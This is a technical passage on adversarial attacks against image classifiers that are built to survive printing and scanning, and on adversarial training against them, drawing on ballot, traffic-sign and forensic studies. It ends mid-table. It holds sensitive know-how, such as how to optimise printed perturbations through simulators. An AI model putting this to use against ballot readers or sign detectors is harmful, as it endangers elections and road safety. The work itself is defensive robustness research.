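L = E[log C(y)] + E[log(1 − C(p(x)))]

E is the average over the training images. Training the discriminator raises L, and training the generator lowers it. If C gives real photographs 0.9 and imitations 0.2, L is about −0.33. If the imitations improve until C gives both 0.5, L falls to about −1.39.

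This loss rewards realism, but an imitation could look realistic without showing the right picture. The two methods prevent this differently.

**Pix2pix** uses paired images. It adds a penalty for the difference between each imitation and the photograph of the same print:

L + λ · E[‖y − p(x)‖₁]

The second term averages the absolute pixel differences, and λ sets its weight. Jan and colleagues also mention squared differences as an option. The file and the photograph must be closely aligned, since a one-pixel shift at a black-and-white edge counts as a large error.

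**CycleGAN** works with unpaired images. It trains a second generator q to turn photographs back into digital files, with a discriminator of its own, and requires a round trip to return the original image:

E[‖q(p(x)) − x‖₁] + E[‖p(q(y)) − y‖₁]

If p replaced a penguin with a realistic photograph of a car, q would be unlikely to recover the penguin, so the first term would be large. Slight misalignment between a file and the photograph of its print does less harm because this loss doesn't compare the two directly.

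### How good was the D2P simulation?

Jan and colleagues varied the number of training prints and measured how closely the pix2pix imitations resembled real photographs:

| Training prints | SSIM |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.40 |
| 150 | 0.44 |
| 200 | 0.45 |
| 250 | 0.45 |
| 300 | 0.46 |

Similarity levelled off at a low value after about 200 prints, a manageable amount of work. In a separate test with 30 images, the team found an SSIM of 0.69 between digital files and photographs of their prints. By this measure, an unaltered file resembled the photograph more closely than the simulator's output did. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different images and may have aligned them differently, and SSIM is sensitive to small shifts. The levelling-off shows that more prints would not have helped this network much, but it does not show that the network's output was accurate.

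The 30-image test was meant to find out how much damage repeated printing does. The team photographed each print, printed the photograph, and continued for four rounds, always comparing the result with the original file:

| Rounds of printing and photography | SSIM | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1,789 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 3,181 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 4,625 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 4,853 |

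SSIM fell most in the first round. Jan and colleagues concluded that an already printed image degrades less when printed again, so an attack added to such an image should survive better. The mean squared error supports this less clearly, since it rose about as much in the third round as in the second.

D2P relies on this idea. It first converts the file X into a simulated print p(X), then uses EOT to find a perturbation that works on p(X) at many sizes, angles and positions. The attacker adds the perturbation to p(X) and prints the result. Because the simulator runs before the attack begins, the gradients pass through the classifier and the EOT distortions but not through the simulator.

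### What the D2P attacks achieved

The team tested D2P on 102 photographs with Inception v3, the classifier used in the 2016 printing experiment. Each attack targeted the label the classifier considered least likely, with a budget of 30/255. The table gives results for prints photographed from directly in front.

| Method | Target label ranked first | Original label ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 97% |
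| Basic iterative attack | 0% | 69% |
| Evtimov and colleagues' method | 55% | 17% |
| EOT | 78% | 3% |
| D2P with CycleGAN | 85% | 0% |
| D2P with pix2pix | 91% | 0% |
| D2P with a real photograph as the base | 84% | 2% |

D2P clearly helped an attacker who wanted a particular wrong label. Its advantage was larger when the team turned the print by 45 degrees, with a success rate of 62% compared with 33% for EOT. For a defender who cares about any error, D2P made the attack only slightly stronger from the front, because EOT alone had already reduced robust accuracy to 3%.

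The comparison also favours D2P somewhat. All the methods had the same budget, but D2P measured it from the simulated print, which already differed from the original file, so its total change to the original could be larger. Real photographs were a more faithful base for the attack than pix2pix imitations but did slightly worse, although the gap was only about seven images. Jan and colleagues suggest that the network's distortions removed some of the detail that helps the classifier, which would make the pictures easier to attack. High attack success is therefore weak evidence that a simulator is accurate.

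Jan and colleagues expected that adding D2P images to a classifier's training data would make it more robust, but they did not test this. Their simulator alters the picture before the perturbation is added, so the perturbation stays sharp. To approximate what a classifier receives from a printed attack, a developer would have to pass the finished image through the simulator again. Jan and colleagues did test their attacks with a different printer and phone, which is relevant to whether a simulator has to match the attacker's equipment.

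### Putting the simulator inside the attack

Purnekar and colleagues trained two simulators, a pix2pix network and a CycleGAN, on scans of 100 printed faces, all made with one colour laser printer and one scanner. They cut the scans into squares of 256 by 256 pixels, which gave 4,678 aligned pairs for pix2pix and 4,914 squares for CycleGAN. The networks learned the changes in colour and texture that this equipment causes. They were placed inside EOT so that the attack could adjust to the simulated printing, while separate EOT distortions covered rotation, zoom and shifts in position.

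The researchers compared the simulated squares with real scans by eye and with two scores. SSIM was 0.84 for pix2pix and 0.87 for CycleGAN. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more similar, was 47 for pix2pix and 45 for CycleGAN. The SSIM values are much higher than D2P's, but the images and devices were different, and the researchers gave no score for the unprocessed files.

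They first attacked a classifier that identifies which printer produced a document, a task used to detect forgeries. The attacker alters a scanned document so that the classifier no longer recognises its printer, then prints it again on the same machine. This is unusually difficult because reprinting restores the traces that the attack removed. At each step, the attack averaged its effect over ten randomly distorted copies, and each simulator had a 50% chance of being included. They then attacked a licence-plate detector, using only the CycleGAN and photographing the prints with a phone.

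| Target | Attack | Budget ε | Success after printing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printer identification, 20 documents | Basic iterative | 0.03 | 10% |
| | With EOT | 0.15 | 25% |
| | With EOT and simulators | 0.40 | 70% |
| Licence plates, 19 images | With EOT | 0.06 | 58% |
| | With EOT and simulator | 0.19 | 74% |

The budgets are on a 0-to-1 scale. A second type of attack on the printer classifier gave similar results, rising from 20% with EOT to 65% with the simulators.

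These figures do not isolate the benefit of simulation, because the attacks that used it also had about three times the budget. In the printer test, the typical change per pixel before reprinting was about 56 levels out of 255 with the simulators and 25 without them. For licence plates, the gain was only three images, 14 instead of 11. Running the attacks with and without simulation on the same budget would show how much the simulator contributes.

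The method shows that gradients can pass through a learned simulator and produce attacks that still work when printed. A developer could generate training attacks the same way, without printing each one. Purnekar and colleagues leave adversarial training with such images to future work.

### Random variation and speed

Pix2pix and CycleGAN normally give the same output each time for the same file, whereas two real prints of that file differ. Purnekar and colleagues added random noise to the file before simulation to get varied outputs. They did not report whether this variation resembled the differences between repeated prints.

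Diffusion models offer a more direct solution. They gradually turn random noise into an image, guided here by the digital file, so each new starting point gives a different simulated print. *Stochastic Digital Twin for Copy Detection Patterns* (Belousov, Taran and colleagues, 2023) compares such a model with other simulators on the dense black-and-white grids used against counterfeiting. The table gives the SSIM between each simulator's output and real recaptures. Turbo is the team's own method, which generalises pix2pix and CycleGAN.

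| Simulator | iPhone photographs | Scans |
|---|---|---|
| None (the digital file) | 0.249 | 0.480 |
| CycleGAN | 0.782 | 0.732 |
| Pix2pix | 0.910 | 0.758 |
| Turbo, best version for phone images | 0.925 | 0.778 |
| Diffusion, average of 21 outputs | 0.915 | 0.769 |

This study also scored the digital file, a baseline the other studies lack, and every simulator improved on it greatly. CycleGAN did worst of the simulators, though it scored slightly above pix2pix in Purnekar and colleagues' tests. Paired training images may matter more for these grids than for faces, because the exact position of each cell is important.

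The diffusion model was no more accurate than Turbo on average, and averaging its outputs removes the randomness that makes it useful. Its individual outputs did reproduce which cells were likely to change between black and white. But it took about 30 minutes to simulate 280 small images once, compared with 15 seconds for Turbo on the same hardware. At those speeds, a ten-step attack on a batch of 128 images would take over two hours with diffusion and just over a minute with Turbo, excluding the time for gradients. A developer might therefore generate attacks with a fast simulator and use diffusion only for a smaller set of finished training images.

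### Mixing the sources

Real and simulated prints can complement each other. Tapia and colleagues trained pix2pix to imitate 600-dpi scans of faces, then trained morph detectors with real scans, simulated scans or both. The average equal error rate was 12.7% with real scans, 21.1% with simulated scans and 5.3% with both. The simulated scans were therefore a poor replacement for real ones but apparently a useful addition to them. However, Tapia and colleagues do not clearly state which test images were real in each comparison, and the combined training set was larger, so realism may explain only part of the difference.

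Hand-built distortions can also fill gaps in a collection of real scans. *Descanning* (2024) describes a network that restores scanned pages, trained on 75% real scans and 25% synthetic ones. The synthetic scans, which have random colour shifts and ink showing through from the back of the page, are meant to help the network handle scanners missing from the collection.

When real prints are too scarce, some developers train mostly or entirely on simulated ones. *Improving the Robustness of Synthetic Images Detection* (Purnekar, 2024) used a CycleGAN to augment the training data for detectors of AI-generated images because printing enough real examples was impractical. A simulator can also run throughout training. According to *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of identity-document fraud, Markham and colleagues put a CycleGAN-based distortion generator inside the training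 loop of a fake-document detector, so that the detector had to keep adapting to new synthetic attacks. Those attacks imitate fake documents rather than adding small perturbations, but adversarial training with a simulated printer would require a similar setup.

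## How is the print-and-scan step built into adversarial training?

In ordinary adversarial training, the attacked image file goes straight to the classifier. To account for printing, a developer first passes the attacked image through a simulated print-and-scan channel, so the attack has to work on the recaptured image. This adds one term to the training objective and can increase the computation several-fold.

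Researchers have studied the parts of this procedure separately. In some of the experiments below, they trained classifiers through random digital distortions, and in others they printed attacks without training on them. They did not train a classifier on attacks optimised through a print-and-scan channel in any of these experiments.

### Ordinary adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

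min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training image, y is its correct label, and f is the classifier with weights θ. The loss L is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The maximisation finds the perturbation δ, within the budget ε, that makes the loss as high as possible. E averages the result over the training images, and the minimisation looks for weights that make this average low.

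Projected gradient descent (PGD) carries out the maximisation approximately:

1. Start with a random change to each pixel, between −ε and ε.
2. Run the classifier on x + δ and calculate the gradient of the loss for each pixel.
3. Raise each pixel by a step size α if its gradient is positive, and lower it by α if its gradient is negative.
4. Cut back any change that exceeds ε, and keep every pixel within the valid range.
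5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until K steps are complete.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8, α = 2 and K = 7 on the 0-to-255 scale. If a pixel's change starts at +3 and its gradient is always positive, the change grows to 5, then 7, then 9, which step 4 cuts back to 8.

The developer then holds δ fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on x + δ. Changing the weights also changes the worst δ, but Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that for smooth functions the worst-case loss still falls if the adjustment is small. Roughly, a small change in the weights moves the worst δ only slightly, and the loss is nearly flat around its maximum. Neural networks are not perfectly smooth and PGD only approximates the maximum, but Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily during training.

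Adversarial training depends on a strong attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step attacks that allowed large perturbations, the networks resisted those attacks but had no robustness to PGD, a multi-step attack.

Rounding errors can also make an attack fail, as Mahmood and colleagues found in ballot classifiers that had no defence. For one image, their ResNet-20 gave "filled" a score of 49.2 and "blank" a score of −48.6. In 32-bit arithmetic, these scores become probabilities of exactly 1 and 0, so the gradient of the usual loss is zero and PGD doesn't move from its starting point. At a budget of 16/255, one ResNet-20 appeared to have a robust accuracy of 65%, but this fell to 0% when the team attacked the difference between the two scores instead. In adversarial training, the same fault would mean the classifier trained on random noise instead of attacks.

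### Adding a random channel

Let t be one random version of the print-and-scan channel, with its own blur, rotation, lighting and noise. The new objective is:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of Eₜ[ L(f(t(x + δ)), y) ] ]

The classifier receives t(x + δ), the recaptured image, instead of x + δ. Eₜ averages the loss over the possible versions of the channel.

The maximisation comes before the average over t because an attacker has to choose one perturbation and print it, and cannot change the print after seeing how the camera blurred it. *CAAP* (2026), which attacks palmprint recognition, similarly separates the patch from its capture. One function places the patch on the image, and a random capture model then distorts the result.

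An average is the wrong measure for some systems. If a car's camera takes many pictures of a sign and one error is enough to cause harm, the attacker needs to succeed only once. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) point out in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* that the best attack would then be very different.

There are far too many versions of the channel to average over all of them. Expectation over transformation (EOT) estimates the average from n random samples:

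Eₜ[ L(f(t(x + δ)), y) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σ L(f(tᵢ(x + δ)), y)

PGD calculates a gradient for each of the n samples, averages the gradients, and updates each pixel using the sign of its average. It draws new samples at each step so that δ does not overfit to a few distortions.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced this method in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. For flat images, they modelled printing and photography as t(x) = Ax + b, where the matrix A moves and mixes pixels and b adds brightness or noise. They attacked 1,000 images and tested each under 1,000 random distortions. On average, the classifier output the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle whose surface pattern made the classifier label it "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs, even though their model of the printer's colours, the lighting and the camera was only approximate.

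### Choosing the budget

Athalye and colleagues found that an adversarial example generally needs a larger perturbation to survive a wider range of distortions. Mahmood and colleagues judged changes unnoticeable up to 8/255 on screen and up to 16/255 in print. A developer who copies a perturbation budget from digital experiments may therefore leave out attacks that nobody would notice on a ballot.

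Training with a large budget is difficult, however. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) found that digital adversarial training of a face classifier made no progress at ε = 16. They could train at ε = 32 by starting at 4 and doubling the budget after each round. On traffic signs, even this gradual method failed at ε = 32, and the classifier mislabelled more than 90% of unattacked images. A channel that removes part of each perturbation should make training at the same budget easier, but these experiments did not include one.

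### A two-pixel example

The attack that works best on screen can be useless for training. Suppose an image has two pixels, a and b, and a classifier calculates the score 3a − b. The attacker wants to raise this score and may change each pixel by up to ε. Printing replaces both pixels with their mean.

| Perturbation in the file | Shift in score before printing | Perturbation after printing | Shift in score after printing |
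|---|---|---|---|
| (ε, −ε) | 3ε + ε = 4ε | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (ε, ε) | 3ε − ε = 2ε | (ε, ε) | 2ε |

Ordinary PGD finds (ε, −ε), because the first pixel has a positive weight and the second has a negative one. To attack through the channel, PGD has to maximize the score after printing. Printing changes both pixels to their average, (a + b)/2, so the score becomes 3(a + b)/2 − (a + b)/2 = a + b. Raising either pixel now raises the score, so PGD finds (ε, ε).

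The model should train on the perturbation (ε, ε), even though it is only half as strong as (ε, −ε) on screen. Once printed, an image perturbed by (ε, −ε) is identical to an unattacked one, so training on the digital version would teach the classifier to resist a pattern that doesn't survive printing.

Printing and scanning can similarly change the ranking of real attacks. Kamal and colleagues printed and scanned 144,000 attacked ballot bubbles. The l2 and l∞ attacks worked best on screen, while the l1 and l2 attacks worked best on paper, depending on the classifier.

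Now suppose that the channel averages the two pixels in three captures out of four and leaves them unchanged in the fourth. The gradient is (1, 1) for an averaged capture and (3, −1) for a sharp one, so the mean gradient is (1.5, 0.5). The best single print is still (ε, ε), which raises the score by 2ε on average, compared with ε for (ε, −ε). If the attacker could choose a new perturbation for every capture, the average increase would be 2.5ε, so training against that attacker would overstate the threat from a fixed print.

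This example also shows why PGD benefits from several samples per step. PGD moves the second pixel in the wrong direction 25% of the time with one sample, but less than 3% of the time with eight. In another 9% of cases with eight samples, the samples cancel out and the pixel doesn't move.

### What different training images can teach

**Training on clean prints only** can teach the classifier that halftone dots, blur and dull colours do not change the label, which should improve its clean accuracy on recaptured images. But in the two-pixel example, this training would never include (ε, ε).

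One method is to run ordinary PGD on the image file, send the result through the print-and-scan channel, and train on the output. This takes hardly more computation than ordinary adversarial training, but the classifier learns only from attacks that survive the channel. None survive in the example, and many of those that Kurakin and colleagues printed didn't either.

Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels could make these attacks more robust. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey, lists this as a way to prepare attacks for the physical world. With a penalty of λ|δ₁ − δ₂| in the two-pixel attack, the net value of (ε, −ε) is 4ε − 2λε, so PGD should produce (ε, ε) instead whenever λ is above 1. The penalty needs no simulated channel, but it accounts only for blur, not for changes in colour.

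Another shortcut is to print and recapture the clean image first, then attack the result. According to Jan and colleagues, Evtimov and colleagues' method optimises a perturbation over several photographs of a clean print. A developer could do the same in training and reuse one set of prints throughout. But the perturbations would stay unrealistically sharp, as they do with D2P.

Optimising attacks through the simulated print-and-scan channel is the full objective, and it trains the classifier on the attacks most likely to survive printing. It still covers only the distortions the developer simulates and the perturbations the budget allows. Stickers require a different maximisation. Wu and colleagues used a plain grey rectangle to find the most damaging position, then ran PGD on the pixels inside it. They simulated the stickers digitally and ignored printing, but a developer could apply the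 print-and-scan transformation t to the altered image in the same way.

A fixed stock of printed attacks becomes outdated as training changes the classifier. In the two-pixel example, training on (ε, ε) lowers both weights by the same amount. If each falls by 2, the weights become (1, −3) and the score after printing becomes −(a + b). The old attack now lowers the score by 2ε, while a new one, (−ε, −ε), raises it by 2ε. The classifier resists every attack in the stock but is as vulnerable as before to new ones. Ordinary training images would normally prevent such a large change, but a real image has thousands of pixels, which leave room for many smaller changes. Printing a new stock from time to time reduces the problem.

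**A denoiser before the classifier.** Mahmood and colleagues put a noise-removing network before their ballot classifiers, then printed blank bubbles attacked with a budget of 16/255. The shares still labelled "blank" were:

| Classifier | Robust accuracy on blank bubbles, after printing and denoising |
|---|---|
| SVM | 0% |
| CaiT | 14% |
| Twins | 84% |
| ResNet-20 | 96% |
| SimpleCNN | 100% |
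| VGG-16 | 100% |

On screen, the same budget reduced all six to 0%, so printing and denoising together stopped many attacks. But these attacks used only the classifier's weights, and an attacker who also used the denoiser's weights might do better. A developer can prepare for this by putting the denoiser r inside the objective, as L(f(r(t(x + δ))), y), so that the classifier trains on attacks that account for the denoiser.

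### Steps that cannot be differentiated

By the chain rule, the gradient through the channel depends on how much each recaptured pixel changes when a file pixel changes, and on how much the loss changes when a recaptured pixel changes. Neither a real printer nor a simulated step such as halftoning provides the first of these.

Xu and colleagues used a real printer and phone and replaced the missing gradient through them with a straight-through gradient. This assumes that changing a pixel in the file changes the corresponding recaptured pixel by the same amount and affects no others.

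The assumption suits halftoning because the printed grey follows the grey in the file when averaged over all starting levels, even though the true gradient is zero for most small changes.

The assumption can fail completely for blur. In the two-pixel example, a straight-through gradient uses the on-screen weights, 3 and −1, so PGD arrives at (ε, −ε), which has no effect after printing. Extra steps do not help because the second pixel's gradient has the wrong sign every time. Brightening the second pixel in the file does brighten it in print, as Xu and colleagues assume, but blur spreads some of that brightness to the first pixel, which has a larger weight. In this example, the straight-through signs are right only if each printed pixel keeps more than three-quarters of its own value and takes the rest from its neighbour.

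Exact gradients are therefore better wherever they can be calculated. Sitawarin and colleagues compared attacks on classifiers that randomly distorted every incoming image. The attacks used exact gradients, straight-through gradients, or gradients from small neural networks trained to imitate each distortion. The table gives the classifiers' robust accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

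| Gradient used by the attack | 21 differentiable distortions | 26 distortions, some not differentiable |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 26% | Not possible |
| Exact where possible, imitation networks elsewhere | Not needed | 25% |
| Straight-through for every distortion | 41% | 36% |
| Imitation networks for most distortions | 65% | 52% |

The imitation networks did worst, partly because each output pixel could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so they couldn't reproduce a crop, which moves pixels much further. Learned simulators of printing may still be useful, since Purnekar and colleagues used them to make attacks that worked on paper. But a simulator whose output looks realistic may not give a useful gradient. For a hand-built print-and-scan channel, a developer could use exact gradients for blur, rotation, resizing and lighting, and straight-through gradients only for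 rounding steps such as halftoning.

### The full training loop

In the pseudocode below, K is the number of PGD steps and n is the number of channels sampled at each step.

```
for each pass through the training set:
    for each batch of images x with labels y:

        # Find an attack that survives the channel
        δ ← random values between −ε and ε
        repeat K times:
            g ← 0
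            repeat n times:
                t ← a new random print-and-scan channel
                loss ← L(f(t(x + δ)), y)
                g ← g + (gradient of loss with respect to δ) / n
            δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
            limit δ to the range −ε to ε
            limit x + δ to valid pixel values

        # Train the classifier on that attack
        t ← a new random print-and-scan channel
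        loss ← L(f(t(x + δ)), y)
        change the weights θ to reduce loss, keeping δ fixed
```

The update uses a new print-and-scan channel so that the classifier doesn't train only on distortions the attack was fitted to. One sample per image is enough because each image in the batch can have its own channel, and averaging over the batch removes much of the randomness.

If t includes a step h that cannot be differentiated, the software replaces h(z) with z + sg[h(z) − z], where sg is the stop-gradient operation from Xu and colleagues' formula.

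For a classifier with two labels, such as "blank" and "filled", the attack can maximise the wrong label's score minus the correct one's. This avoids the zero gradients that Mahmood and colleagues found. Sitawarin and colleagues found that this type of loss gave more consistent gradients across random distortions, which made their attack stronger.

### Counting the computation

Each gradient requires a forward pass, which calculates the loss, and a backward pass, which calculates how the loss changes with the pixels or weights. One batch needs K × n forward-backward passes for the attack and one more for the weight update.

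| Training method | Forward-backward passes per batch |
|---|---|
| Plain training | 1 |
| Ordinary adversarial training, 10 steps | 10 + 1 = 11 |
| Through the channel, 10 steps, 1 sample | 10 + 1 = 11 |
| Through the channel, 10 steps, 4 samples | 40 + 1 = 41 |
| Through the channel, 10 steps, 8 samples | 80 + 1 = 81 |

Measured training times roughly match such counts. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports 780 minutes for plain training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes for adversarial training with seven steps, which is 6.9 times as long, compared with 8 times by the count. At 780 minutes per pass, ordinary ten-step training would take about 6 days, and training with eight sampled channels about 44 days, plus the time needed to simulate the channel.

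The simplest way to reduce computation is to sample fewer channels. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which designs patches for traffic signs, uses four random distortions per step as a compromise between robustness and computation. For a fixed number of passes, a developer can also take more steps with fewer samples in each. Sitawarin and colleagues cite a standard bound on the error after K steps of roughly 1/K + σ/√K, where σ measures the randomness of the gradient. Averaging n samples divides σ by √n, so the second term depends only on the total K × n, while the first shrinks as K grows. The bound therefore favours more steps, though it assumes a simpler kind of function than a neural network's loss.

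Shafahi and colleagues' "free" method avoids separate attack passes by using one backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation δ. It trains on the same batch several times in a row and goes through the training set fewer times to compensate. With eight repeats, training took 785 minutes and gave a robust accuracy of 46.8%, compared with 45.8% for the seven-step method. Clean accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 87.3%. These figures are for digital images. A developer could sample a new print-and-scan channel at each repeat, but each update to δ would then depend on a single sample.

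Adversarial training can be ineffective if its attacks use too few optimisation steps. Sitawarin and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the full loop. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, using 50-step attacks optimised through random digital distortions. The table gives robust accuracy under digital attacks.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
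|---|---|---|
| Random distortions, no adversarial training | 29.9% | 6.3% |
| Random distortions and adversarial training | 41.3% | 8.7% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, no random distortions | 45.3% | 37.1% |

Adversarial training through the distortions helped considerably on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on Imagenette, and ordinary adversarial training did better on both. Sitawarin and colleagues blame weak training attacks, since their attack kept improving for more than 1,000 steps.

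Their setting may be harder than printing because the classifier deliberately distorted each incoming image, using a wide range of effects, and averaged its predictions over several distorted copies. A flatbed scanner varies much less, so an attack through it should need fewer steps. A street camera may be closer to their case. A developer can check whether K steps are enough by running the training attack for ten times as many steps on a few batches. If the loss keeps rising well beyond K steps, the classifier is training on attacks that are too weak.

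## How well does training on printed images work?

There is no known study in which researchers trained a classifier on printed attacks, or on attacks optimised through a simulated print-and-scan channel, and then tested it on real printed attacks. One may exist, but the nearest published experiments each omit at least one of these steps. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), which compares defences against adversarial stickers, describes earlier physical testing of such defences as insufficient.

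There is better evidence about the parts of the defence than about the combination. Training a classifier on printed images that contain no attack can restore most of the accuracy it loses on such prints. But it doesn't reliably stop attacks, and experiments on digital images suggest that the training data has to include adversarial examples too.

### The closest experiments

*DARTS* (2018) presents what it calls the first analysis of adversarial training against attacks designed to survive physical conditions. The researchers attacked a traffic-sign classifier, printed some of the altered signs as 30-inch posters, and drove past them at about 16 km/h with a camera behind the windscreen. When the system detected an altered sign, the undefended classifier gave it the attacker's chosen label 93% of the time.

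The team then trained a defended version. Half of the training loss came from ordinary images and half from one-step digital attacks with a budget of 0.3. They left the physically robust attacks out of training because each one took too long to compute. In a simulation of physical conditions, the success rate of 440 attacks fell from 36.65% to 2.47%.

This is a large drop, and training required no printing. But all the reported results for the defended classifier are simulated, even though the team had already printed and filmed signs. Each attack also tried to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder than causing any error. Mądry and colleagues found that training on one-step attacks prepares a classifier poorly for stronger ones.

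The training gave no protection against lenticular prints, ridged sheets that show different pictures from different angles. A driver might see one genuine sign while a camera mounted lower records another. The classifier correctly labels the sign the camera records, so there is no error for training to fix.

Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, also printed their attack but tested the defence on digital images. They trained a network to add realistic rust, cracks and dirt to pictures of road signs, then searched for damage that would make a classifier mislabel the sign. Printed "50" speed-limit signs with this damage fooled an undefended classifier when photographed with an iPhone indoors and outdoors.

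As a defence, the researchers added such damage to half of the training images and retrained the classifier. On one of two sets of signs, the attack's success rate fell from 96% to about 50%, and accuracy on unattacked images rose. The researchers appear to have altered the training images only once. If so, the attacks in those images became outdated as the classifier's weights changed, which may be why so many new attacks still worked.

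Two other experiments tested defended models on real camera images. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026), adversarially trained detectors did very well on videos of adversarial clothing, but the clothing was designed to fool undefended detectors. For *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2018), researchers added 100 computer-rendered images with adversarial lighting to a classifier's training data, then tested it on photographs of real oranges under projected light patterns. They concluded that training on rendered images can improve performance on real photographs, but described the experiment as preliminary. It involved no prints.

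### Training on unattacked prints

In the ballot studies of 2025 and 2026, both teams used ordinary prints to train a denoiser, but neither reports training a classifier on them.

Mahmood and colleagues trained their denoiser on 10,000 printed and scanned bubbles, using the squared difference between its output and the original file as the loss. They also trained it to leave 10,000 digital images unchanged, so that it could handle unprinted images. The training data contained no attacks.

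The team measured clean accuracy on 1,000 bubbles, half blank and half filled. SVM is a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results. SimpleCNN and ResNet-20 are convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image. Twins is a transformer, a newer design that combines information from distant parts of the image.

| Classifier | Digital originals | Printed and scanned | Printed, scanned and denoised |
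|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 93.7% | 80.6% | 92.4% |
| SimpleCNN | 100% | 75.0% | 100% |
| ResNet-20 | 100% | 76.4% | 99.6% |
| Twins | 100% | 85.5% | 100% |

Printing made the bubbles darker and noisier. If SimpleCNN's only errors were reading blank bubbles as filled, it misread half of the blank bubbles without any attack. The denoiser corrected nearly all of the errors caused by printing, but it made the images somewhat less sharp and reduced the SVM's accuracy on digital images from 93.7% to 91.3%.

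Kamal and colleagues' denoiser had less to correct, because their four classifiers already labelled 93.6% to 97.2% of the unattacked scans correctly. The denoiser raised this to between 97.2% and 99.4%. The SVM gained the most, at 4.1 percentage points, followed by a transformer called CaiT, at 2.5. The other two classifiers gained less than half a point each.

Before denoising, ResNet-20 labelled 76.4% of scans correctly in the 2025 study and 97.2% in the 2026 study. For the later study, Kamal and colleagues mixed blank and filled bubbles on every sheet, because sheets with only blank bubbles caused problems with the scanner's contrast. They also printed a black bar at the bottom so that the scanner could set its brightness. However, they used a different printer, scanner and set of training images too, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. Careful scanning may provide much of the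 benefit that developers hope to get from training on prints.

Adding prints from more machines does not always help. *Printing and Scanning Attack for Image Counter Forensics* (2020) trained detectors of manipulated images on prints from one printer, then on a combined set from three. The combined set did not improve performance on a single printer.

A developer could also train the classifier itself on prints, which would avoid the denoiser's blurring. The ballot studies did not compare the two methods.

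### Attacks on printed ballots in 2025

Mahmood and colleagues tried to make each of six classifiers read 500 blank bubbles as filled. They used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with a loss that avoids the vanishing gradients described earlier. They calculated each attack using the classifier without the denoiser.

The table gives the percentage of bubbles that each classifier still read as blank. The first column of figures is for attacks on screen, and the rest are for denoised prints. Budgets are out of 255, and the team considered changes of up to 16 unnoticeable on paper.

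| Classifier | Screen, 8 | Print, no attack | Print, 4 | Print, 8 | Print, 16 | Print, 32 | Print, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0 | 84.8 | 98.4 | 22.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CaiT | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.4 | 13.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Twins | 0 | 100 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 84.4 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| ResNet-20 | 0 | 99.4 | 100 | 98.4 | 96.2 | 99.6 | 80.4 |
| VGG-16 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 81.2 |
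| SimpleCNN | 45 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Accuracy on screen was a poor predictor of accuracy on paper. Against on-screen attacks with a budget of 8, CaiT classified every bubble correctly and ResNet-20 classified none correctly. Against printed attacks with a budget of 16, CaiT's accuracy was 13.6% and ResNet-20's was 96.2%. SimpleCNN resisted every printed attack up to a budget of 64, at which the changes are easy to see, and failed only when the attacker could change pixels without limit.

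Some of the figures seem to reflect something other than the strength of the attack. Twins misread about 16% of the bubbles at every budget from 4 to 64, whereas a working attack should cause more errors as its budget grows. The SVM read 68 more of the 500 bubbles correctly under a small attack than under none. Mahmood and colleagues call such reversals unexpected and point out that their attacks did not account for printing noise. Differences between sheets could also explain the reversals. The printed attacks all started from blank bubbles, so the contrast problem that Kamal and colleagues later noticed may have affected this test.

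The results also don't show how much of the protection came from the denoiser. Every printed attack in the table passed through it, and the team didn't report results for the same prints without it. Either the printing or the denoiser may have stopped the attacks that failed.

The classifiers' ordinary training images also affected robustness. The classifiers in the table were trained on 42,679 clear bubbles and 423,703 artificial "swatches", noisy images designed to fall near the line between blank and filled. Mahmood and colleagues also trained versions on the clear bubbles alone. Printed attacks on these versions were ineffective, but their accuracy on the mixed set was below 80%. The team ruled out this way of gaining robustness because a machine that counts real ballots has to deal with ticks, crosses and stray pen marks.

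They attribute this to ambiguous examples, which move the classifier's dividing line to where attacks are easier. A classifier trained only on empty and fully filled bubbles can put the line anywhere in the wide gap between them. One that must recognise a light pencil stroke as a vote has to put it closer to blank paper, so a fainter perturbation can cross it. Adding difficult unattacked images to the training data can therefore make a classifier more useful but less robust.

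### The 144,000 printed attacks of 2026

Kamal and colleagues printed adversarial examples from six kinds of attack on four classifiers, with six budgets for each attack and 1,000 bubbles for each budget. Half the bubbles were blank and half were filled, and the attacks tried to make the classifiers read blank bubbles as filled and filled bubbles as blank.

The table gives robust accuracy at the budgets that the panel of election-security experts chose as unnoticeable. The first figure in each cell is for attacks on screen, and the second is for the same attacks after printing, scanning and denoising.

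| Attack and budget | SVM | VGG-16 | ResNet-20 | CaiT |
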